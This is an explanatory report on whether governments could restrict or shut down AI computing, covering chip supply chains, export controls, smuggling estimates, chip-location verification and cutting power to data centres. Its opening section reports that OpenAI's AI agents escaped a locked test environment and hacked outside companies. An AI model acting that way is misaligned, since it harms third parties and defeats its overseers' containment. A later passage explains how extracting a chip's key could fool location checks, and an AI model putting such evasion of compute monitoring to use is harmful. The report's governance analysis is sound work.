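# Shutting down or restricting large AI computing infrastructure: feasibility and the limits set by rivalry between states

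## What it would mean to shut down or restrict AI computing

The most capable AI systems depend on specialised processors that fill very large data centres. A government that wanted to slow, limit or stop the development of these systems could therefore target the hardware. It could require operators to report what they run, forbid training above a certain size, order machines off, or close the factories that make the chips. People who propose this mostly fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either because somebody uses it to build a weapon or because its developers lose control of it. Whether restrictions would work depends partly on engineering, since somebody has to find, count and watch the machines, and partly on rivalry between states. A country that restricts its own computing while a competitor carries on may fall behind, so each would want proof of what the other was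 doing.

Restricting AI computing was a subject for specialists until July 2026, when it became a practical political issue after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

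*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers did not want a pause at that point. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They worried that AI systems may soon automate AI research, while competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints it along with a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that it was too soft. Soares thought better "security measures" would be useless against machines that can improve themselves. By mid-September the letter had nearly 1,400 signers, but *What Would Need to Happen to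 Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) noted that President Trump had shown no interest in pacing and that Beijing had rejected it.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built to carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. Many are GPUs, which engineers first developed for drawing computer graphics. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually compare them with the H100, a data-centre GPU from the American company Nvidia, and count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, does this in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* by comparing each chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second with the H100's. "Compute" means both this kind of processing power and the chips that supply it.

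A cluster is any group of chips that works as a single system. Fast links connect the chips, because training stalls when they wait for one another's results. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the chips, along with its power supply and cooling. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. The largest in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power available to its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. The computing capacity of the largest site at any given time has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

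These machines are used to train AI models and to run them. During training, the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data over weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model, for users or for research, is called inference. MIRI's Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for its training, but that a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it afterwards. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. It is therefore much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to keep it out of use once it exists.

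The same chips can be used both to train AI models and to run them for customers, which is called inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that over the year roughly half of its compute went to research and training and half to inference for customers. An order to switch off a whole data centre would stop the training runs that worry governments, but it would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with those runs.

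### Measuring a training run

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP, and the sum is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. The rest is lost because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and the network. An H100's top speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. NVIDIA advertises nearly twice that, but the higher figure applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the model's weights.

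Take 10,000 H100s that run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In October 2023, President Biden signed an order requiring American developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The cluster in the example would need about 290 days to reach that threshold, and one with 100,000 H100s would need about 29. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had been trained with that much computation. The first in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, and the trend suggests there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

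A compute threshold, meaning an amount of compute above which a government monitors, licenses or forbids an activity, can apply to different parts of this formula. A limit on total FLOP is closest to what matters, the size of the model that comes out, but checking it requires knowledge of what the chips did and for how long. A limit on FLOP per second requires little more than a count of chips. It leaves a gap for the patient, though, because a small cluster that runs for long enough reaches the same total as a large one. (Draft treaties have proposed ceilings on total FLOP that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, and 1,000 H100s could pass the lowest of these within a month.)

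Outsiders can also make a rough estimate of a site's computing capacity from its electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. This is somewhat low for actual H100s. A standard server with eight of them uses 10.2 kW, so with cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's formula gives nearly 14 MW at peak for 10,000 chips. Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply about 19 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 11 MW two years later. Ten megawatts is therefore a fair working figure for 2026, but inspectors who relied on it would have to keep raising their estimate of how much computing a given power supply can support.

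### Why compute is the usual point of control

Building a frontier model also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle try to restrict any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for restricting hardware instead. Frontier developers cannot do without it, and the computing resources used for frontier training have doubled about every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Large clusters are easy to detect because of their size, cooling equipment and power demand. Chips come in whole numbers and have published speeds, so officials can count them and add up their computing power. Whoever holds a chip can also deny others access by unplugging it, and processing time that one user takes is not available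 to another.

AI computing is also concentrated in a small number of firms. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Data, algorithms and skilled people look much harder to control than computing hardware. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy, and no authority can withdraw them once they are published. Sastry and colleagues point to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Skilled people are hard to measure and have rights. A state may refuse a researcher a visa, but it cannot ration what the researcher knows without giving up freedoms that most democracies would want to keep.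 Barnett still thinks a lasting halt would also need some restrictions on research, and takes some comfort from how few people can advance the frontier.

There are good objections to relying on hardware. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and Sastry and colleagues concede that a specialised model, such as one for biology, might be dangerous at a small fraction of frontier scale. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are calculating. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers may start using other types of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises many existing policies for assuming, without demonstrating, that such controls are technically feasible.

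The objection about proxies matters less for a halt aimed at the largest general-purpose models, as long as developers keep training them on tens of thousands of chips. It would matter a great deal if the goal were to prevent every dangerous use of AI by controlling hardware. The feasibility objection is harder to set aside, because it applies to frontier models as much as to any others.

### From reporting to destruction

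The table lists measures governments could take, from mild to severe. The last column shows roughly how easily a state could reverse each one.

| Measure | What happens | Can a state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers and data-centre owners tell the government about large clusters and training runs | Yes, at once, though officials keep what they have learned |
| Licensing | Developers need permission before a large run, and cloud companies check for it before they rent out chips | Yes, at once |
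| Cap on training runs | Runs above a set total of FLOP stop; smaller runs and inference continue | Yes, almost at once, because the clusters are intact |
| Stop to new construction | Existing data centres keep working but nobody builds or extends one | Yes, but the lost building time does not come back |
| Powered-off chips | Operators cut the power and inspectors confirm it | Yes, fairly quickly, if the equipment has stayed in working order |
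| Stop to chip production | Factories make no more AI chips | Slowly, and without the output lost in the meantime |
| Destruction | Operators or inspectors wreck the chips | No; the state has to obtain new ones |

This ranking by severity is approximate. Powering chips off ends services the same day, while stopping chip production leaves every existing machine running, and most users of AI would notice nothing for some time. Stopping production ranks as more severe here because restarting a supply chain takes longer than restoring power to a building.

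Biden's order was at the mildest level of restriction. It covered training runs as well as any cluster with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s by the arithmetic above. Barnett mainly proposes a cap, under which states would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres and forbid training beyond a threshold. Existing models would stay in service unless they were dangerous. Barnett would have states power down clusters under a rival's inspection only as a last resort, when nobody trusts the monitoring, because this gives up the economic value of inference. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat complete shutdown and a halt to chip production as fallback options.

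A government that only wants to slow AI development still needs much of this apparatus, because it has to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Barnett argues that slowing development requires largely the same apparatus as halting it. The milder steps are therefore useful preparation for the harsher ones, which also gives opponents of a halt a reason to resist the milder steps.

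A restriction that is easy to undo is easier to accept, because a state can lift it if the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared, but it is also easier to abandon. A state that has merely capped its training runs could start a forbidden one the next morning. Destroying its chips would prevent this, so a rival would find that more reassuring than a promise. In a negotiation, each side has reason to want the other's restrictions to be permanent and its own to be temporary.

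### Three tasks

Any measure states choose has to cover the right machines. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into keeping new chips inside the regime, finding existing chips outside it, and preventing misuse of the chips within it.

Keeping new chips under supervision means tracking each one from the factory to a monitored data centre. Because the industry is growing fast, the tracked chips would soon provide most of its computing power. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so about three-quarters of what it was using at the end of the year was new to the company.

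Declarations made when a state joins the agreement should reveal most existing chips, and inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to search for the rest. If new supply is tightly controlled, one thorough search at the outset might be enough, because the hidden stock cannot grow. If new chips leak past the controls, the search would have to continue indefinitely.

Preventing misuse concerns machines whose existence is already known. Inspectors, cameras, power meters and rerunning declared work can help show that a data centre is complying with the rules, and if doubts remain, it can be turned off.

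Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight existing proposals and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitoring known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training requires less hardware, because a small data centre looks like any other commercial building. Where the search fails, they write, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show." Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what either would do if it caught the other in a violation.

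## Stopping the supply of new AI chips

Very few companies have the machines and skills needed to make modern AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could control new chips, and could halt production altogether if tracking failed. The evidence mostly supports them, provided that China's chip industry either takes part or stays far behind.

### From design to rack

Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design most AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), they had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and two-thirds of the computing capacity. Most of these companies own no chip factories (fabs) and send their designs to TSMC for manufacture.

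TSMC uses light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, and the finest patterns need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Each wafer yields many logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply data to the logic dies fast enough to keep them working. TSMC then mounts logic and memory side by side on a base of very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is CoWoS. Other firms build the packaged chips into accelerator boards, then servers, then racks, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains.

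| Stage | Main suppliers | Scale | How close China is to replacing it | Governments that could order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | The world's entire supply | Prototype only; mass production around 2030 or later | Netherlands |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | About 90% of 3.2–3.5 million wafers a year | SMIC has half of TSMC's transistor density, and probably still will in 2030 | Taiwan |
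| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of a $35 billion market in 2025 | Two generations behind; large volumes likely between 2028 and 2030 | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | Nothing yet at TSMC's scale or yield | Taiwan |
| Servers and racks | Many firms, including Supermicro and Dell | No dominant supplier | Huawei already ships its own | Taiwan, United States and others |

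Stopping production at some of these stages would do much more collateral damage than at others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Much of the remaining logic goes into phones and computers. If Taiwan closed TSMC's advanced fabs, it would cut off many products that have nothing to do with frontier AI, whereas closing the packaging lines would affect almost nothing besides AI chips. It would also take effect sooner, because packaging takes place about 8 weeks before a chip ships and logic fabrication about 16. A ban on new EUV machines would take the longest to have any effect, because fabs would keep using the machines they have.

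Packaging is probably easier to copy than lithography, though. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity roughly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and nobody has built a lithography industry that fast. A short stop could rely on controlling packaging alone, but one meant to last for years would also need controls on lithography and memory.

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could together stop nearly all AI chip production outside China. The US foreign direct product rule also extends American export controls to certain foreign goods that depend on American technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, reported that about two dozen countries, including Japan and South Korea, had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals. Because the initiative's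 purpose is to compete with China, its members might not agree to close their own factories. Only the Chinese government could order SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, or CXMT, its largest memory maker, to stop production.

### Keeping track of each chip

Governments would probably try to track chips before they tried to halt production. Under Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, officials would follow each chip to a monitored data centre and normally refuse permission to move it out again. They would also close any fab whose output they could not track.

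Inspectors could compare the records of different companies to find gaps. One of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs contains eight stacks of HBM, for example. If memory makers reported that they had delivered eight million stacks for Blackwells and Nvidia registered only 900,000 finished GPUs, up to 100,000 chips would need explaining. (Some would turn out to be factory rejects, so inspectors would have to see the scrap as well.)

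A comparison of import records with a stock count has already raised suspicions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but that Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it listed the equipment at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but the comparison could not show where they went, and nobody has proved it.

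Once a chip is in a data centre, somebody has to confirm that it stays there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech and a high-tech way to do this. In the low-tech one, inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras. Inspectors could start almost immediately, but only if the host country let them in.

The high-tech version uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within four milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 600 km away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, and using several servers can narrow down its location. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, so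 the servers can identify it.

The weak point of location checks is the chip's key, because anyone who extracted it could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for the chip while the chip worked elsewhere. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the same research, chip makers have not designed their current security to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. Location checks could still make smuggling much harder, but for a state with its own chip engineers, it would be wise for inspectors to check in person that the chips are where they are supposed to be.

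None of this covers chips sold before the register began, including a large number whose owners nobody outside the industry has identified.

### What export controls have done

American export controls on China are the closest thing to a real test of how well governments can keep AI chips from a determined buyer, though they are meant to hold back one country rather than slow AI everywhere. The United States banned sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the ban a year later. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, then loosened the rules later that year. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

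Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that China has received about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, including chips that China makes itself, against 72% for the United States. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that these will total 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW to power them, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). This is about 21 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice what OpenAI's fleet needed at the end of 2025.

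Nobody knows exactly how much of this gap the controls caused, but it must be a good part, since Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

Some AI chips reach China illegally. Epoch AI estimates the number smuggled at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each is likely to sell, and gives a median of about 700,000. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The ranges are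 wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

The median would be about 3% of the world's AI compute but a third of China's. If one organisation gathered 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and ran them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twenty times the threshold in Biden's order. The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, so this is unlikely unless a government collects them.

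Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite leaks in export controls as evidence that no AI agreement could be enforced. They want the United States to deny chips and tools to China as broadly as possible. But that policy has to stop the same smugglers without help from the Chinese authorities. Selling export-controlled chips is currently legal inside China. An agreement that Beijing signed and was willing to enforce would close that market, and would probably leak less than the current controls. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that Beijing would sign and then cheat, so the disagreement is about whether China would intend to comply.

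Until recently, it was also generally legal for a Chinese company to rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the rules on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

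"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Data centres that pool their resources count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for many American-owned buyers.

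This rule brings export control closer to the supervision a compute agreement would need, because it depends on who uses a chip as well as where the chip is. It is also harder to enforce. Officials can inspect a crate, but a customer may hide its parent company behind several shell companies, and the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

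Governments can also reopen the supply. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States allowed China to buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this is over four times the median estimate for everything smuggled up to the end of 2025. The chips were slow to arrive, partly because the Chinese government also had reservations. Nvidia had built about 250,000 by early March 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, and reportedly paused production while it waited for China to approve the imports. The flow of chips to China has depended on policy changes in both countries at least as much as on smuggling.

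### What a production stop would leave running

If every country, including China, stopped making AI chips at the end of 2026, the world's AI computing power would shrink only as existing chips wore out, which would happen slowly.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12–16 million were already running, and that the total had tripled in a year. Since 2024, the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. This gives a rough figure for the end of 2026:

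sold by the end of 2024: 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 7 million

sold in 2025: 20 − 7 ≈ 13 million

sold in 2026: 13 × 2.5 ≈ 33 million

total by the end of 2026: 20 + 33 ≈ 53 million

The estimate for 2026 looks about right, since Nvidia alone should supply 23 million chips and Google added another 2 million in the third quarter. About 5 million of the 7 million chips sold by the end of 2024 were sold that year, given that new capacity grew 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025.

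The calculation also depends on how long a chip lasts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI hardware generally lasts for several years, but the exact figures are controversial. The table therefore uses two illustrative cases, one in which every chip stops working exactly three years after its sale and one in which every chip stops working after exactly six.

| End of year | Still working if chips last 3 years (million H100-equivalents) | Still working if chips last 6 years (million H100-equivalents) |
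|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 51 | 53 |
| 2027 | 46 | 53 |
| 2028 | 33 | 53 |
| 2029 | 0 | 51 |
| 2030 | 0 | 46 |
| 2031 | 0 | 33 |
| 2032 | 0 | 0 |

Computing capacity would fall very little at first, because most of the chips are new. Even with the short lifespan, the world would still have 33 million H100-equivalents two years after the stop, well over half of what it started with and more than it had at the end of 2025. With the long lifespan, capacity would take five years to fall that far. Real chips would fail more gradually, without the sudden drop to zero.

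The longer lifespan is probably closer to what would happen. Many owners retire working chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. After a stop there would be no newer chips, so owners would have a strong reason to repair the ones they had. Epoch AI found that leading chips drop out of frontier training a median of 3.9 years after release, but this too happens because better chips replace them.

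The computing power in use would rise for the first few months after the supply stopped. At the end of 2025, operators had yet to install between 4 and 8 million of the H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold. If the backlog were similar at the end of 2026, operators would still be installing those chips in 2027, along with any half-finished chips that governments allowed factories to complete.

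Stopping chip production would not prevent the next training run. One per cent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2026, about 530,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Governments would have to cap training or switch machines off to prevent runs of that size.

A stop would prevent further growth in the world's stock of AI chips. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would sell about 80 million more H100-equivalents in 2027. A one-year stop would leave the world with 53 million instead of more than 130 million. That is a large difference for anyone worried about what developers could train in 2028, and a stop requires action at a few dozen factories rather than at every data centre.

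One drawback of stopping production is that any hidden chips would remain as large a share of the total as before. If production continued under a good tracking scheme, the same number of hidden chips would soon be a small share, and a secret cluster would matter less because other clusters would be growing.

### How long the bottlenecks will last

Critics argue that supply controls push rivals to build their own supply chains, after which the controls no longer work. China is trying to build one, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to train new ones. It also notes that China's efforts began well before the AI boom, so the controls cannot have started them, although the controls have given Chinese AI companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei.

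Chinese chip firms have made modest progress so far in overcoming the American restrictions, although a Huawei executive said in 2025 that they had largely succeeded, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory. Nearly all the rest use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before a ban in December 2024 or smuggled in afterwards, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

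China is likely to ease its memory bottleneck first. At the end of 2025, CXMT was starting production of about 5,000 HBM wafers a month, and analysts expect 100,000 a month in 2028. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100-equivalents that year using Chinese memory, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. By then, the weakness of the chips themselves would matter more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density TSMC will achieve for Nvidia's newest generation, because SMIC has no EUV machines.

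SMIC relies on immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology that shines longer-wavelength light through a film of water. SMIC can make 7 nm-class chips this way by printing each layer in several passes, which is slow and costly. ASML has 98.7% of the market for these machines too. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not produce immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The following month ChinaTechNews, in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), relayed a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass production. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) named a supplier, Shanghai Aishengna, which had delivered its first five machines for chipmakers to test.

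Some commentators concluded that this refuted the forecast, which seems premature. The five machines are still in testing, short of commercial-scale production, and James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares China's planned output of five a year with 130 for ASML. But China has begun sooner than many analysts expected.

China is much further from producing its own EUV machines. James notes that its prototype has not yet made a chip. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up presented an EUV light source made with 90% Chinese parts. Its output is 15 watts, compared with several hundred for ASML's commercial sources. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production, and the light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

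Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of these bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years, and think that strict enforcement could extend it to ten. Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for China suggests that five may be more accurate. In that scenario, China's memory makers expand very rapidly, and Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

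If other countries kept building, that output would still leave China far behind. If they had all stopped at the end of 2026, the same output would equal between a quarter and a third of the world's existing stock in a single year. China's remaining factories would matter more the more completely other countries stopped. A stop without China might therefore hold for three or four years, after which it would mostly help China catch up.

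If China joined an effort to stop the supply of new AI chips, it would have to close or register the production lines at SMIC and CXMT, and a rival's inspectors would need to confirm it. The danger would then be a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today because a fab capable of making frontier chips is too large and complex to hide. They expect secret production to become more feasible as dangerous training needs less hardware, since older and simpler factories would then be good enough.

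## Switching off and dismantling data centres: power, law and cost

If chip production stopped, tens of millions of AI chips would keep running for years, so a government that wanted a quicker reduction in computing power would have to turn machines off. Turning off a data centre is technically simple, but few governments have clear legal authority to order it, and doing it everywhere would be very expensive.

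### How a large site gets its power

A gigawatt (1,000 MW) can supply about 750,000 American homes, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). An AI data centre of that size usually draws its power from the high-voltage transmission grid through a substation on or near the site, where large transformers lower the voltage. Cables carry the power to each building, and smaller transformers lower the voltage again for the server racks and cooling equipment. Staff can use circuit breakers at each stage to cut power to a row of racks, a building or the whole campus.

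If the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly and carry the load until backup generators, usually diesel, have started. Operators rarely need this backup equipment, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy demand from AI*. At AI sites, batteries also smooth out swings in demand. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop work together, so a site's demand can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

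The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. According to Enlit, an energy trade publisher, the IEA expects these sites to use 465 TWh in 2030, three times the 2025 level. That means they used about 155 TWh in 2025, an average of roughly 18 gigawatts (GW). The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world consumption that year at 28,600 TWh. AI-focused data centres accounted for about 0.5% of this, and all data centres for 1.7%.

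Power equipment takes a long time to replace. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows delays of between two and six years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. In the United States, a grid connection can take up to seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a report by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. These delays have led data centre developers to build their own power plants.

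### Who can cut the power

When a data centre depends on the grid, the utility can cut off its power by opening the breakers at the substation. Backup batteries and diesel generators would then keep some or all of the chips running until the fuel ran out, so officials would also have to stop fuel deliveries or send somebody to shut down the generators.

A site with its own gas turbines can keep running without power from the utility. xAI started its Colossus data centre in Memphis in July 2024, but the 150 MW substation did not deliver power until November, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin as data centers rush to turn on*. xAI used gas turbines in the meantime. The two Colossus sites now have 1,498 MW of working turbines, by Cleanview's count. To switch off a site like this, a government would need the pipeline company to cut off the gas, the owner to cooperate,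 or its own people at the controls.

Such sites were still unusual in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that only 2 GW of on-site gas generation was running at data centres worldwide, compared with the 18 GW that AI-focused sites used on average in 2025. When the industry research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed the major AI clusters, all except Musk's ran on grid power.

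Developers have announced far more than this. By mid-2026 they were planning 189 GW of gas-fired capacity for American data centres, although Semafor's *Data center demand drives gas development surge* (2026) notes that most of the projects are at an early stage and that turbines are scarce. The IEA expects much less, about 15–27 GW by 2030, but even the low end of that range would be more than seven times what was running in March 2026. It calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant has to build 30–70% more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. It thinks most developers would still rather connect to the grid. Some sites will have both kinds of supply. The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, was due to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI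 data centers*.

Governments could therefore switch off most AI computing through the utilities in 2026, but may not be able to by 2030. They would need to contact relatively few sites, because the 86 in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

### Shutting down a site

In an orderly shutdown, operators would first stop accepting new jobs, move customers to other sites where they could, and save a checkpoint of any training run in progress. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights and the other data needed to resume the run. Inspectors would care what happened to it, because the company could send it to another data centre and carry on training there.

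Staff would then power down the servers in stages, with the cooling still running. Staging protects the grid as well as the chips, because power stations have to match demand from second to second and a sudden loss of demand pushes up voltage and frequency. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia in July 2024 caused data centres there to drop about 1,500 MW at once, and grid operators had to act quickly to bring the voltage down. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) warned in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* that in the worst case such swings could black out millions of Americans. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that Texas regulators voted unanimously in July 2026 for rules meant to prevent cascading outages. The rules concern accidental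 disconnections, but a government would create the same problem if it ordered every site in a region to switch off at the same moment. The risk would be small if it spread the order over a day or two and warned the grid operator.

Once the machines were off, inspectors could lock the breakers open and put tamper-evident seals on them, on the generators and on the fuel lines. They could also have the chips taken away in their racks. Nvidia's GB200 racks each hold 72 chips and draw about 130 kW, so if a sixth of the power went to cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt site could power about 6,400 of them. The IEA says an AI rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck. A crew that disconnected and loaded 100 racks a day would need about nine weeks.

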